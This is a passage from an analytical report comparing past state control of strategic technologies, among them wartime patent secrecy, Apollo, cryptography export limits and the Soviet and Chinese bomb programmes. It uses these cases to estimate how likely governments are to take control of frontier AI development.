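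Congress never loosened the government's monopoly on atomic weapons, and it kept the restricted-data rules. It divided atomic energy into weapons, fuel and reactors, which let it release the parts with civilian customers and keep control of the rest. If the government had treated atomic energy as a single technology, it would have had to choose between control and commercial development.

### Invention secrecy

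Wartime patent secrecy is the best-documented case of rapid retreat. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, traces the system to a law of July 1940 that revived a First World War programme. Patent examiners passed sensitive applications to a special office, where staff from four agencies reviewed them. One agency's recommendation was enough to impose a secrecy order, but all four had to agree to lift it, which could take six months. Inventors had no right of appeal. An official of the time said the natural tendency was to "play it safe" and leave orders in place.

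The patent office issued about 11,200 orders during the war, covering roughly one application in 25. At the height of the programme, it sequestered between a quarter and a third of patents in communications and computing, a field that included radar. On 30 August 1945, before Japan formally surrendered, officials met to plan the end of the system and agreed to lift every order on 30 November unless an agency asked for an exception. Fewer than 800 remained at the end of the year, most of them on nuclear energy.

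In 1951, before the wartime emergency officially ended, Congress made secrecy orders a permanent peacetime power through the Invention Secrecy Act. The Act kept the penalties but added a right of appeal and limited each order to a year unless an agency renewed it. The rate of new orders has since fallen about two-hundredfold from its wartime level. Between 2005 and 2015, the patent office issued 1,171 new orders on 5.8 million applications, or about one in 5,000.

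Gross also measured how the wartime orders affected later invention. He compared how often firms patented in a technology area before and after the war, using firms that had patented before 1940 and received at least one order. Firms with a larger share of secret applications in an area were more likely to stop patenting there, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It came mainly from small firms and firms without OSRD contracts, which could not sell a secret invention to the public and did not have the government as a customer.

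Because the orders were lifted en masse, an invention filed in 1940 usually stayed secret for years, while one filed in 1945 did so for only a few months. Among firms without OSRD contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940, after adjusting for the same trend in similar patents that were never secret. Most of the gap came from citing patents filed three or four years after the original invention, and it later faded. Gross interprets this as a missing generation of follow-on work, not a permanent loss of the ideas.

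He also looked for new chemical terms in the product catalogues of DuPont, which received more secrecy orders than any other American chemical manufacturer. The 1944 and 1946 catalogues included almost none of the terms that first appeared in secret patents, compared with about 10 per cent of other new terms. The difference had disappeared by 1949.

Secrecy kept the information from spreading. New words from the titles of secret patents were no more common than other new words in patents and books until 1945, when their use jumped. Gross cannot fully determine whether firms invented less or only patented less, although large firms, which would have found it easier to switch to trade secrets, changed least. He also notes that the 1951 act may have prolonged the effects, since a firm that had lost one invention to secrecy could reasonably fear losing another. Even so, the results suggest that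 lifting a control does not immediately undo its effects.

### The steel seizure

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against the president, six to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black's opinion for the Court held that the president needed authority from Congress or the Constitution to seize the mills, and had it from neither. In 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and had decided against it. The government returned the mills at once, and the workers struck for 53 days.

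Truman had held the railways for almost two years, until that May, and no court had stopped him, because Congress had left in place the 1916 clause covering transport in wartime. He had no such law for steel. A forgotten reserve power can therefore determine what a government can do in the next crisis, whatever the state of the rivalry.

The steel ruling also shows that control can recede during a war. The Court ended the seizure while the war continued and the White House still supported it. However, the Court did not rule out emergency takeovers of private firms, and several justices made clear that Congress could authorise them.

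### Rivalry or inertia

| Case | What receded | How fast | What stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | Federal direction | 16 months after the armistice | Wartime seizure power; tighter regulation |
| Radio | Navy direction and most ownership | 16 months | Emergency takeover power; limits on foreign ownership of RCA |
| Production and price controls | Direction of industry | Weeks to about 15 months | Some controls, such as those on rents |
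| OSRD | The agency | About two years | Federal research contracts |
| Rubber plants | State ownership | Ten years | Temporary duty to keep plants available |
| Atomic energy | Monopoly on reactors, then on fuel | Eight and 18 years after the 1946 act | Weapons monopoly; restricted data |
| Invention secrecy | Most wartime orders | Three months | Permanent power to issue orders |
| Steel mills | Direct seizure | Eight weeks | Congress's power to authorise seizures |

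Governments usually stopped directing civilian industry soon after the crisis ended, kept the assets they owned until private buyers wanted them, and tended to keep their reserve legal powers longer still. This supports the last premise of the rivalry hypothesis, that control recedes when the crisis ends, for direction of industry but not for reserve powers.

Continuing rivalry might explain why some controls stayed. *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect* (Hall and Yonk, 2025), the introduction to a collection of studies on Higgs's theory, describes an extension of the theory to overlapping crises. Coyne and Hall apply it to American nuclear weapons, arguing that the Soviet threat followed the German one before the state had time to retreat. Another study in the collection, by Yonk and Alec Stamm, draws on relations between the United States and China since the 1970s to propose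 a ratchet between two countries. Each country treats the other's expansion as a new crisis and expands in response, so neither has much opportunity to scale back.

These arguments cannot explain why the railway and radio powers survived the 1920s, when there was no comparable enemy. Inertia is a better explanation, since politicians lose nothing by keeping an unused law. But inertia cannot explain why Congress sold the rubber plants and opened nuclear power to private firms during the Cold War. Commercial demand explains both decisions. For the weapons monopoly and the secrecy act, rivalry and inertia predict different outcomes only after the rivalry ends. Both controls outlasted the Soviet Union, which counts against rivalry with Moscow as the whole explanation, though governments would have reason to restrict nuclear weapons even without great-power rivals.

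The secrecy programme gives the clearest evidence of inertia because the procedure changed while the officials and the inventions stayed much the same. When four agencies had to agree before a secrecy order could be lifted, relatively few were lifted. Once officials set a date on which orders would end unless an agency objected, thousands ended in a single day. Officials changed the rule because the war had ended, but how much control survived depended on the rule.

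## Long rivalry without general war: the United States, the Soviet Union and China

The Cold War is a better test of the effect of rivalry than the Second World War, because the United States, the Soviet Union and China spent decades preparing for a general war with one another that never happened. In the programmes of the Second World War, the effect of rivalry cannot be separated from the effect of mobilising a whole economy.

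Relations between Washington and Moscow were hostile from 1947, eased during the détente of the 1970s, worsened again from 1979, and improved rapidly before the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. China fought American troops in Korea, fell out with the Soviet Union around 1960 and clashed with Soviet troops on the border between the two countries in 1969. It began to repair relations with Washington in 1971 and with Moscow in the 1980s.

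### American missiles

Soviet hostility alone did not make American officials treat long-range missiles as urgent. In July 1947, when the rivalry was already plain, the Army Air Forces cancelled an intercontinental ballistic missile project, and for several years afterwards they preferred bombers. Then American physicists learned to make hydrogen bombs light enough for a missile to carry, and early in 1954 a committee under the mathematician John von Neumann warned that the Soviet Union might be ahead.

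That May, the Air Force gave its highest research priority to Atlas, the first American intercontinental missile, according to FAS's *The 6555th, Chapter III, Section 1*, part of the history of a missile-testing unit. In July it put Brigadier General Bernard Schriever in charge of a new Western Development Division to manage the work. Schriever needed engineers who could judge what the contractors were doing, and on his recommendation the Air Force hired a private company, Ramo-Wooldridge, to direct the other firms' technical work on the government's behalf.

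This arrangement created a conflict of interest, and Air Force/Space Digest (1964) describes how the Air Force tried to limit it. Officials invited qualified companies to compete for each part of the missile, and a committee from the agencies managing the programme assessed the bids. Ramo-Wooldridge gave technical advice but had no say in the final choice. Other companies still objected to its position, and in 1960 the Air Force sponsored a non-profit body, the Aerospace Corporation, to take over much of the supervision.

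Schriever gained authority mainly at the expense of other officials. In September 1955 President Eisenhower made the Atlas missile the top research priority and ruled that only a president could change this. Two months later the defence secretary approved a plan to simplify the missile programme's administration, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ten Crucial Years' Highlights of the USAF Missile Program*. Because of its presidential priority, Atlas also received funding before it was proven to work, according to the magazine's *USAF's Missile Program*. Schriever used some of his freedom to keep a competing missile, Titan, in development as insurance against failure. A different company built Titan, which ran about a year behind Atlas.

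The missile programme supports the premise that governments centralise decisions under rivalry, though most of the decisions it centralised had previously been made by the Pentagon's own offices, not by firms. Later centralisation also had other causes. The foreword to Johnson's *The USAF and the Culture of Innovation* calls it ironic that Robert McNamara, defence secretary from 1961, used Schriever's procedures to bring ever more decisions under his control. McNamara wanted to restrain the armed services' spending, and would have had reason to do so whatever the Soviet Union did.

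### Apollo

President Kennedy proposed a Moon landing in May 1961, six weeks after the Soviet Union put the first person in space. In November 1962 he privately told James Webb, the head of NASA, in a taped White House meeting, "I'm not that interested in space." He wanted to beat the Soviet Union, and thought nothing else could justify the cost.

In November 1961 NASA, a civilian agency, reorganised itself for the Moon landing, and two years later it did so again to strengthen project management, according to a NASA history. George Mueller, who took charge of human spaceflight in 1963, brought in Samuel Phillips, an Air Force general who had managed the Minuteman missile, to direct Apollo. Mueller also ordered engineers to test all three stages of the Saturn V rocket together on its first flight, overruling the Alabama team that had designed the rocket and wanted to test the stages one at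 a time.

Most of the people who did the work were not government employees. American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* gives these figures:

| Workforce | 1960 | Mid-1960s |
|---|---:|---:|
| NASA civil servants | 10,000 | 36,000 (1966) |
| Contractors' employees | 36,500 | 376,700 (1965) |

NASA spent between 80 and 90 per cent of its budget on contracts. The Saturn rockets cost $9.3 billion to develop, and more than 250 subcontractors supplied their main builders (American Spacecraft, *The Program Management Concept*). The government owned some of the plants, including the New Orleans factory where Boeing built the first stage of the Saturn V, but the companies stayed private.

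NASA received about 4 per cent of federal spending at its peak in the mid-1960s. Funding tables in Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo* put the Apollo programme at $2.97 billion in the 1966 budget year. That was 2.2 per cent of the roughly $134.5 billion the federal government spent that year. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* estimates that the whole lunar effort cost $28 billion, unadjusted for inflation.

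NASA used little coercion because companies wanted the contracts. The main exception was a priority rating that Kennedy approved in April 1962, which required suppliers to fill Apollo's orders ahead of most others. Apollo therefore provides little evidence about whether governments compel companies when bargaining fails. As in the Manhattan Project, the government directed the work closely but paid private firms to do most of it. In the same period, Congress left commercial satellite links to Comsat.

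NASA's budget began to shrink after 1966, three years before the first Moon landing and well before détente. The Vietnam War and domestic programmes were competing for the money, and much of what the Moon programme needed had already been built. Contract jobs could disappear quickly, but the agency remained. Its size has not closely followed international rivalry since then either. China is preparing its own Moon landing, yet the Planetary Society's *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* reports that about a fifth of NASA's employees left in 2025, and that the remaining 14,000 or so are its smallest workforce since before Kennedy's 1961 speech.

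### Cryptography

Cryptography, the making and breaking of codes, is the hardest American case for the rivalry hypothesis. In the 1950s and 1960s the state had a near-monopoly on advanced work. The National Security Agency (NSA), created in 1952, employed many of the country's specialists and classified their results. Companies needed a licence to export encryption equipment because the law treated it as a munition.

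The monopoly weakened in the 1970s, when banks and computer companies needed to protect data. IBM designed a cipher that the government adopted in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard. Before its adoption, IBM and the NSA bargained over the length of its *key*, the secret number used to encrypt and decrypt messages. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. The NSA wanted 48 bits and IBM wanted 64. They settled on 56, which gives about 72 quadrillion possible keys.

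Academic work was harder for the NSA to influence. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published *New Directions in Cryptography*, which showed how two people who had never met could agree on a secret key even if an eavesdropper heard everything they sent. The next year, three researchers at MIT devised a practical system for encrypting and signing messages. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had discovered the main ideas between 1970 and 1974 and kept them secret. This gave GCHQ a lead of only a few years, because university researchers could reach the same results without special materials or large machines.

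In 1978 the NSA tried to force inventors to keep their cryptographic work secret. At its request, the patent office issued secrecy orders on an encryption device by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, and on a cheap voice scrambler by a group of inventors in Seattle. Officials withdrew both orders within months, after the inventors protested publicly. That year government lawyers advised that using export rules to censor academic cryptography would be unconstitutional. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, turned to negotiation, and in the early 1980s researchers could send the agency their papers for comment before publication but were free to ignore its advice.

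Officials tried to compel people first and bargained afterwards, which is the opposite of the order the hypothesis predicts. They also kept to the voluntary arrangement in the early 1980s, when relations with Moscow were worse than they had been for about twenty years. The cryptography case therefore weakens both the premise that rivalry leads governments to take decisions away from researchers and the premise about compulsion.

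In the 1990s the US government's main worry at home was that police would lose the ability to tap telephones. In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed *key escrow*, in which the government keeps a spare copy of encryption keys. Each telephone would contain a "Clipper" chip with its own key, and two federal agencies would each hold half of it. Investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen in. The scheme was voluntary, though officials hoped that government purchases would make it the standard. A year later Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could keep the chip's encryption while disabling the part that gave investigators access. Few people bought the telephones, and the scheme failed.

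Export limits affected companies more. American firms could easily sell mass-market software abroad only if its keys were 40 bits or shorter. In 1995 a French researcher broke a 40-bit key in eight days using spare time on ordinary computers. In 1996 the government raised the limit to 56 bits for companies that promised to add a way for officials to recover keys. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values as a 40-bit one, but in 1998 a civil liberties group built a machine for less than $250,000 that found one in 56 hours.

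In January 2000 the US government let companies export retail encryption products with keys of any length to most countries, after a technical review. By then foreign companies were selling strong encryption, programmers were giving it away online, and online shopping depended on it. An appeals court had ruled in 1999 that the source code of encryption software was protected speech, although it later withdrew the decision to rehear the case.

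The export limits eased after the Soviet collapse, as the hypothesis predicts, but they outlasted the Soviet Union by eight years, and commercial pressure better explains their end. Cryptography remained strategic, and weak public control did not mean that the state had lost interest in it. Documents leaked in 2013 described an NSA programme, costing about $250 million a year, to influence commercial products covertly. In 2020 the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF reported that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, in 1970 and had read its government customers' messages.

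### The Soviet atomic project

The Soviet state already owned every major laboratory and factory, so its atomic project could take decisions away from other parts of the state but not from private firms. Soviet scientists began a small bomb programme during the war. Holloway (2004) explains in *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* that Stalin turned it into a high-priority industrial effort only after Hiroshima.

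On 20 August 1945, five days after Japan announced its surrender, Stalin signed an edict of the State Defense Committee (1945), the small body that had run the Soviet war effort. The edict created a nine-member Special Committee to supervise everything from uranium mines to the finished bomb. Lavrenty Beria, who oversaw the secret police, headed the committee and also took charge of atomic espionage. A First Chief Directorate under the Special Committee would run the laboratories and factories. The Special Committee had its own account at the State Bank, and it had ten days to recommend which organisations the Directorate should take over. Nobody could interfere in the Directorate's work or ask about it without special permission from the State Defense Committee.

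Stalin abolished the State Defense Committee that September, as the country returned to peace, but he kept the Special Committee for almost eight years. This is strong evidence that rivalry can centralise a technology without a general war. In practice the committee answered directly to him, according to Goncharov, Komov and Stepanov in *The Russian Nuclear Declassification Project*. Even so, it missed its deadline. A government resolution of June 1946 required the first plutonium bomb to be ready for a ground test by 1 January 1948, but the test took place about twenty months later, on 29 August 1949, although the designers had intelligence on the American bomb and were copying it as closely as they could.

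The Soviet government rewarded its weapons scientists well. Staff at the bomb laboratory in Sarov received high wages, extra food and good housing at a time of severe shortages. Prisoners built the site. Andrei Sakharov, who worked there on the hydrogen bomb, recalled that guard dogs escorted the prisoners to work (quoted in The Moscow Times' *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb*).

The uranium mines show how compulsion began. Medvedev's *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag* reports that the authorities could not find volunteers to work in the remote mountains of Central Asia, and that the Soviet uranium industry had only 500 workers at the end of 1944. Stalin transferred the industry to the secret police that December. By August 1945 the new mining combine was using 2,295 prisoners, and by 1950 it had 18,000 workers, including 7,210 prisoners. Many of the others belonged to deported minorities.

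The Soviet government had been using forced labour in remote regions since the late 1920s, as the historian Kate Brown notes in *Securing the nuclear nation* (2015). Its use of force after recruitment failed is therefore weaker support for the third premise than it may seem. Fear of an American bomb gave officials a new use for existing camps. Estimates of prisoner numbers vary widely. For the plutonium works near Kyshtym in the Urals, Brown cites figures from 8,400 to 40,000, while Medvedev gives 20,376 for the end of 1947.

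In December 1948 the Soviet interior ministry ordered 2,000 prisoners from Sarov who had finished their sentences to a camp in the far north-east, where they could not reveal what they had built. Secrecy also affected people who had never been prisoners. The plutonium works poured radioactive waste into the Techa river, and residents kept using the water for years because nobody had told them what was in it.

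A physicist with an international reputation could refuse and be punished less severely. Pyotr Kapitsa, one of the two physicists on the Special Committee, complained to Stalin late in 1945 that Beria was like a conductor who could not read the score, and asked to leave. Stalin let him go, but Kapitsa lost the directorship of his institute in 1946 and spent the following years working at his country house. In the United States, by contrast, Groves had bargained with a reluctant DuPont.

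Coercion became milder in 1953 because Stalin died, not because the rivalry eased. On 26 June, less than seven weeks before the first Soviet hydrogen bomb test, the leadership arrested Beria and abolished the Special Committee. The Ministry of Medium Machine Building, a new ministry with a deliberately dull name, took over. Amnesties released so many prisoners that managers at the plutonium site complained of a labour shortage. The ministry nevertheless kept growing. By the late 1980s it had some 150 institutes and plants and more than a million employees, according to *New Perspectives on Russia's Ten Secret Cities* (Bukharin, Cochran and Norris, 1999).

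When the rivalry with the United States eased, weapons production fell sharply but the state kept control of the industry. The Soviet Union stopped making highly enriched uranium for weapons in 1988 and shut ten of its thirteen plutonium reactors between 1987 and 1992. A programme to move the plants into civilian production began in 1988 and failed, partly because the plants had little investment and their managers did not understand markets. In 1999 about 750,000 people still lived in ten closed cities behind double fences. Bukharin and colleagues add that residents favoured the fences as protection against crime. The Soviet case is therefore evidence against the premise that governments give powers back when a rivalry eases.

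### China's bombs, missiles and satellite

In January 1955, Mao Zedong decided to build an atomic bomb. China was then in a crisis over islands held by Taiwan, and American leaders had hinted at using nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union helped at first, then withdrew its experts in 1960. China was now at odds with both superpowers and in the middle of a famine, and some Chinese leaders wanted to slow the programme. Nie Rongzhen, the marshal in charge of weapons research, argued successfully for continuing.

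Central authorities decided who would give up scarce resources. In July 1961 the Chinese Communist Party Central Committee (1961) instructed the health ministry to send about 50 medical researchers and doctors to the nuclear ministry and told the trade unions to give it a large sanatorium. The committee also ordered that all the nuclear ministry's freight travel as military transport, for secrecy and speed.

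These orders still had to pass through many organisations, and in November 1962 the party created a Central Special Commission to coordinate them. The prime minister, Zhou Enlai, led it, with seven vice-premiers and seven other senior officials. The commission could assign tasks to almost any ministry and settle disputes between ministries. In 1965 the party added missiles and satellites to the commission's remit. As in the Soviet Union, centralisation took decisions away from other state bodies rather than private firms, since China had nationalised nearly all private industry by 1956.

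Zhou followed the work closely. At 1.30 a.m. on 11 October 1964, Zhou (1964) reported to Mao that the first bomb would be ready to explode between 15 and 20 October, depending on the weather. He had told only eight people the timing, according to ThePrint, an Indian news outlet. The test succeeded on 16 October. China fired a missile with a nuclear warhead in 1966, exploded a hydrogen bomb in 1967 and launched a satellite in 1970. Chinese writers call the effort "two bombs, one satellite", and Chinese leaders now cite it as a model for their "whole-nation" technology policy.

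The Defence Horizon Journal's *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* attributes the programme's success to steady party support, good organisation and protection from Mao's interventions. But the protection was incomplete, and in 1968 a mob beat the rocket scientist Yao Tongbin to death during the Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign against supposed enemies within the party and society. Mao's domestic politics was disrupting the programme just as the conflict with the Soviet Union approached its most dangerous point.

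After 1978 Deng Xiaoping directed military factories to make civilian goods as well. Weapons plants began making motorcycles, refrigerators and minivans, and Changhong, a radar factory in Sichuan, became one of the country's largest makers of televisions. By official figures, civilian goods rose from about 8 per cent of the defence industry's output in the late 1970s to more than 70 per cent by the mid-1990s. Many of the products lost money, so these figures overstate the policy's success.

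The timing fits the rivalry hypothesis only partly. China established full diplomatic relations with the United States in January 1979, but it still faced a large Soviet army on its border and fought a short war with Vietnam, a Soviet ally, that February. Deng did not tell his generals until 1985 that a major war was unlikely for a long time. He wanted economic growth, and the factories had spare capacity.

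Conversion also left the nuclear weapons programme under central direction. Members of the Central Special Commission, including Deng, discussed the programme's priorities with a leading scientist in 1978 and 1979, according to the US National Defense University's press (NDU Press, 2015). The converted factories largely stayed in state ownership. China's experience therefore supports the premise that governments give powers back, but only for everyday production.

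### Rivalry, war or political system

| Case | When rivalry grew | When rivalry eased | Premises supported | Premises damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US missiles and Apollo | One Air Force division and one civilian agency gained direction | Agencies stayed; Apollo's decline began earlier | Fear of coming second; centralisation | Return of powers, weakly |
| US cryptography | No return to compulsion after 1979 | Export limits lasted until 2000 | Return of powers, weakly | Centralisation; compulsion after bargaining |
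| Soviet atomic project | One committee took over institutes and plants | Output fell; state control stayed | Fear of coming second; centralisation | Return of powers |
| China's bombs, missiles and satellite | One commission directed many ministries | Factories made civilian goods; the state kept the weapons programme | Fear of coming second; centralisation | None clearly |

All three governments imposed central direction without a general war, but rivalry alone was not enough to produce it. American missiles had low priority until a light warhead looked possible, and cryptography remained outside central direction even though officials considered it vital. The centralised programmes needed large factories or scarce materials that a government could allocate, whereas cryptography needed mathematicians and, later, ordinary computers.

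Differences in political system explain coercion much better than they explain centralisation. American officials offered contracts, while Soviet officials used prisoners, and Soviet forced labour declined after a change of leader even though the rivalry continued. This fits Friedberg's view that domestic institutions limited what the US government could demand.

The Soviet Union had a command economy, but its Moon programme was less centralised than the American one. The Soviet government divided money and authority among competing design bureaus, whose chiefs disagreed about which rockets and fuel to use. It did not commit to a landing until 1964, three years after Kennedy did, and its Moon rocket failed on all four test flights.

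China is also not a fully independent test of the effect of political systems. Soviet advisers helped design its ministries and its first nuclear plants, so similarities between the two communist programmes may come from copying as much as from rivalry.

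## How far past programmes are a guide to AI

Histories of single programmes show how governments took control of a technology, but not how often they do so. Estimating the frequency requires a list of important technologies and a rule for deciding who controlled each one. Both depend on judgement, and small changes to either can reverse the result.

### Counting past innovations

One exploratory study examined how likely the US government is to control the first artificial general intelligence. It used unpublished data from the researcher Bill Anderson-Samways on 27.5 innovations between 1886 and 2023. The innovations include general-purpose technologies, ambitious goals that scientists in a field set and reached, and technologies with important civilian and military uses.

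The study counts the government as in control if it could make at least half of the important decisions about development and deployment just before the technology first succeeded. Joint projects with firms can qualify, but ordinary regulation does not. The car and the laser score 0, the first synthetic virus scores 1, and the digital computer scores 0.33 because several bodies developed it under different arrangements. The scores add up to 7.7, which gives the study's main result:

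7.7 ÷ 27.5 = 28 per cent

This figure leaves out milder forms of state control. The US government could inspect every frontier lab, license training runs and vet staff, and AI would still count as private as long as the companies made most of the decisions.

A *reference class* is the set of past cases from which someone estimates a probability for a new case. Narrower classes within the same data give different answers:

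| Reference class | Innovations under US government control | All innovations | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Whole list | 7.7 | 27.5 | 28% |
| World wars and Cold War | 5.37 | 15.5 | 35% |
| All other years | 2.33 | 12 | 19% |
| Expensive technologies | 3 | 8 | 38% |
| Cheaper technologies | 4.7 | 19.5 | 24% |

"Expensive" here means that the developer's costs, as a share of the economy, would equal at least $1 billion today. Someone who thinks the US-China rivalry resembles the Cold War would start from a 35 per cent chance of government control, and someone who thinks cost matters most would start from 38 per cent. Wars often lead governments to pay for expensive technology, so the two classes probably share cases. Treating war and cost as independent would give an expensive technology developed in a cold war about a 45 per cent chance of being under government control, but it would count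 the same evidence twice.

The study's adjustments are more cautious. Giving each expensive case three times the weight of a cheaper one raises the estimate to 31 per cent. Assuming a US-China cold war for the next ten years gives 30 per cent, and assuming ten years of peace gives 20 per cent.

The gap between 35 per cent in wartime and 19 per cent in peacetime, which appears to support the rivalry hypothesis, depends on two disputed scores. One reader objected to the score of 0 for the decoding of the human genome, because the US government started and directed the Human Genome Project and paid for most of it. The reader also objected to the same score for the aeroplane, because companies such as Boeing and Lockheed worked for the government in the Second World War. The study's method places both inventions in peacetime. Changing the genome's score to 1 raises the peacetime share from 19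 to 28 per cent. Changing both scores raises it to 36 per cent, slightly above the wartime share.

The objection about the genome is the stronger of the two. The Wright brothers flew in 1903 without any government control, and the wartime factories came decades later. But the reader answered that, by the same reasoning, AI is already a private invention, because academics devised neural networks, the kind of model behind today's AI, long ago with little government involvement. Governments often step in between invention and large-scale production, as the US Army did with fission, so a score can depend on which stage the scorer chooses. The study acknowledges that its scores mix stages, and argues that nobody yet knows which stage will be decisive for AI.

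The figure for expensive technologies is also fragile because it rests on three cases, and the atomic bomb is presumably one of them. Without the bomb, the share falls to two in seven, or 29 per cent, not far above the 24 per cent for cheaper technologies. A single programme may therefore account for most of the apparent effect of cost.

The Manhattan Project also affects a related estimate, that contractors completed only 22 per cent of the innovations under government control. The study treats people in the project as working primarily for the government, although DuPont and other companies employed most of them. Counting the bomb as a contractors' achievement would raise the figure to about 35 per cent.

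These data are compatible with any starting estimate from about 20 to 40 per cent. They are too few to show whether rivalry has any effect.

### A life cycle of technology politics

In her Oxford doctoral thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, Leung (2019) studied fewer cases in more depth. She looked for technologies that, like AI, have many uses, can make their developers a great deal of money, and matter to national security. She argues that the politics of such technologies follow a common pattern.

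Her model has three actors. The state wants economic growth, military strength and protection from the technology's risks. Firms want profit, and researchers want to pursue their research. Relations between them change over three phases:

1. *Emergence and promise:* the state pays for most of the early research, which is too uncertain for private investors.
2. *Commercialisation and proliferation:* products reach the market, private money follows, and firms overtake the state and universities as innovators.
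3. *Consolidation and contestation:* a few firms dominate the market and clash more often with the state, typically after a conspicuous accident or misuse has frightened the public.

As the technology matures, the state becomes less able to build it and relies more on what firms make. Regulation becomes easier, because officials can write rules for particular products and companies. The state also tries harder to stop firms from selling the technology to adversaries.

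In Leung's model, state control tends to grow as the technology matures, even if the rivalry stays the same. AI matured while relations between the United States and China worsened, so tighter control fits both her model and the rivalry hypothesis. But if relations improved for several years, her model implies that controls would generally keep growing, while the rivalry hypothesis implies that they would recede.

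Leung considered seven technologies and chose aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography, all in the United States. She left out nuclear technology because its range of uses was too narrow, so her cases don't include the most popular analogy for AI. She also left out microprocessors because she rated their relevance to security as low. That rating now looks too low, since advanced chips became the main target of US export controls on China in 2022.

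She built the model from earlier research and intuition, then refined it as she studied the three cases, so it was likely to fit them. The years since 2019 are a fairer test. She made three predictions about AI.

She expected Washington to use export controls to keep AI from its adversaries but doubted they would work well on software. The government did impose them, as she expected, and the most important ones restrict chips and chipmaking equipment, which is consistent with her doubts about software.

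Leung also expected AI firms to divide over military work, and thought that a few prominent firms might go on refusing it while less visible ones took it. In 2018 Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, after more than 4,000 employees had protested. The start-up Anduril then began working on the project. Firms have differed since, but not in the way she expected, because the prominent ones have also moved towards military work. OpenAI dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024, and Google withdrew its pledge not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025. By 2026 Anthropic was arguing with the Department of War over the terms on which the military could use its models, not over whether to supply them.

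Her third prediction was that researchers would lose influence, and the evidence is mixed. In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 employees over protests against a cloud contract with Israel, a much harsher response than in 2018. But in November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he was back within days. AI staff can still force a company to change course if nearly all of them are willing to resign, though in this case they were supporting the chief executive rather than resisting him.

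Leung deliberately kept her predictions conservative by extending trends she could already see. This probably made them more accurate, but it makes her model less useful for predicting a sudden state takeover. None of the model's three phases ends with the state running the technology again.

### Lessons from the bomb, and the trouble with famous cases

Ord lists several reasons why AI may not follow the course of the atomic bomb. The world is not close to total war, AI is not in itself a weapon, and companies may do much of the work that competing national programmes did then. He still considers the bomb a valuable case because all five major powers tried to build one, so researchers can compare the failures with the success.

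One of his lessons concerns bottlenecks. He separates the requirements for a bomb that had substitutes from those that did not. Every programme needed uranium, but a reactor for making plutonium could use either graphite or heavy water as its *moderator*, the material that slows neutrons down. British and German scientists both measured graphite incorrectly and rejected it. The Americans later told the British about the error, but the Germans never discovered it. They therefore depended on heavy water, which came mainly from a plant in Norway that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. The sabotage would have mattered far less if Germany had known that graphite worked.

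Cutting off an input stops a rival only if the rival has no substitute or does not know of one. This applies to export controls on chips as much as to heavy water.

In the early 1940s governments did not know whether an atomic bomb would take a few years or several decades to build, and a government that spent too little would get nothing for its money. Ord compares this to an auction in which every bidder pays, including the losers. The bombing of Hiroshima proved that the investment could succeed, and the Soviet Union expanded its programme at once. An AI company demonstrates what is possible every time it releases a better model. A state-run project could hide its results for longer, but only if it did not sell them.

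Writers return to the Manhattan Project because it was huge, dramatic and successful, and the state ran it. If state-run programmes are more likely to become famous, a list of famous cases will exaggerate how often states take control. Suppose that governments take over 20 out of every 100 strategic technologies, and that 80 per cent of the takeovers become famous but only 20 per cent of the other cases do. The famous cases will then consist of 16 takeovers and 16 others, so states will appear to take control half the time when the true figure is 20 per cent.

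A systematic list reduces this bias but does not remove it. Anderson-Samways's data omit two obvious candidates, the gene-editing method CRISPR and the F-35 fighter programme. The list also contains only innovations that succeeded, so it leaves out failed state programmes, such as the Soviet Moon rocket, and private efforts that ran out of money. It may help to estimate who will develop a technology first, but not whether state control makes success more likely.

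### Seven features compared

Whether the older programmes are a good guide to AI depends on which of their features led to state control and whether AI shares those features. AI differs from the bomb and Apollo programmes in most of the features below.

| Feature | Atomic bomb | Apollo | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of capital | Federal budget | Federal budget | Mainly companies and their investors |
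| Main facilities | State-owned plants | State-owned and company plants | Company-owned data centres |
| Civilian users during development | None | Very few | Large numbers of businesses and individuals |
| Staff | Free to leave, but with few rival employers for bomb work | Mostly contractors' employees | In demand at several competing labs |
| Critical foreign supplies | Uranium ore, much of it from the Belgian Congo | Few | Advanced chips, mostly from Taiwan |
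| Copying | Requires a nuclear industry | Requires a space industry | Possible by copying a file, given machines to run it |
| Finishing point | A working bomb | A crew on the Moon and safely back | None agreed |

Washington depends on foreign chips for AI, much as it once had to secure uranium from abroad for nuclear weapons. But uranium ore can be stockpiled for years, while chips soon fall behind newer designs. Chipmakers also need a steady supply of specialised equipment, materials and skilled workers, so an invading army could capture a chip factory and still be unable to run it. This makes foreign chipmakers hard to take over and gives Washington a reason to bargain with them and their governments instead.

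### Money and machines

Ord estimates that spending on the bomb reached about 0.4 per cent of US gross domestic product (GDP) in 1944, its peak year. Apollo received $2.97 billion in the 1966 budget year, when GDP was roughly $800 billion, so its share was about 0.37 per cent. Applying these shares to a US GDP of about $31 trillion, roughly its level in 2025, gives the following comparison:

| Spending | Share of US GDP | Amount in today's economy |
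|---|---:|---:|
| Manhattan Project, 1944 | 0.4% | $124 billion |
| Apollo, 1966 | 0.37% | $115 billion |
| Four technology firms' planned capital spending, 2026 | 2.3% | $725 billion |
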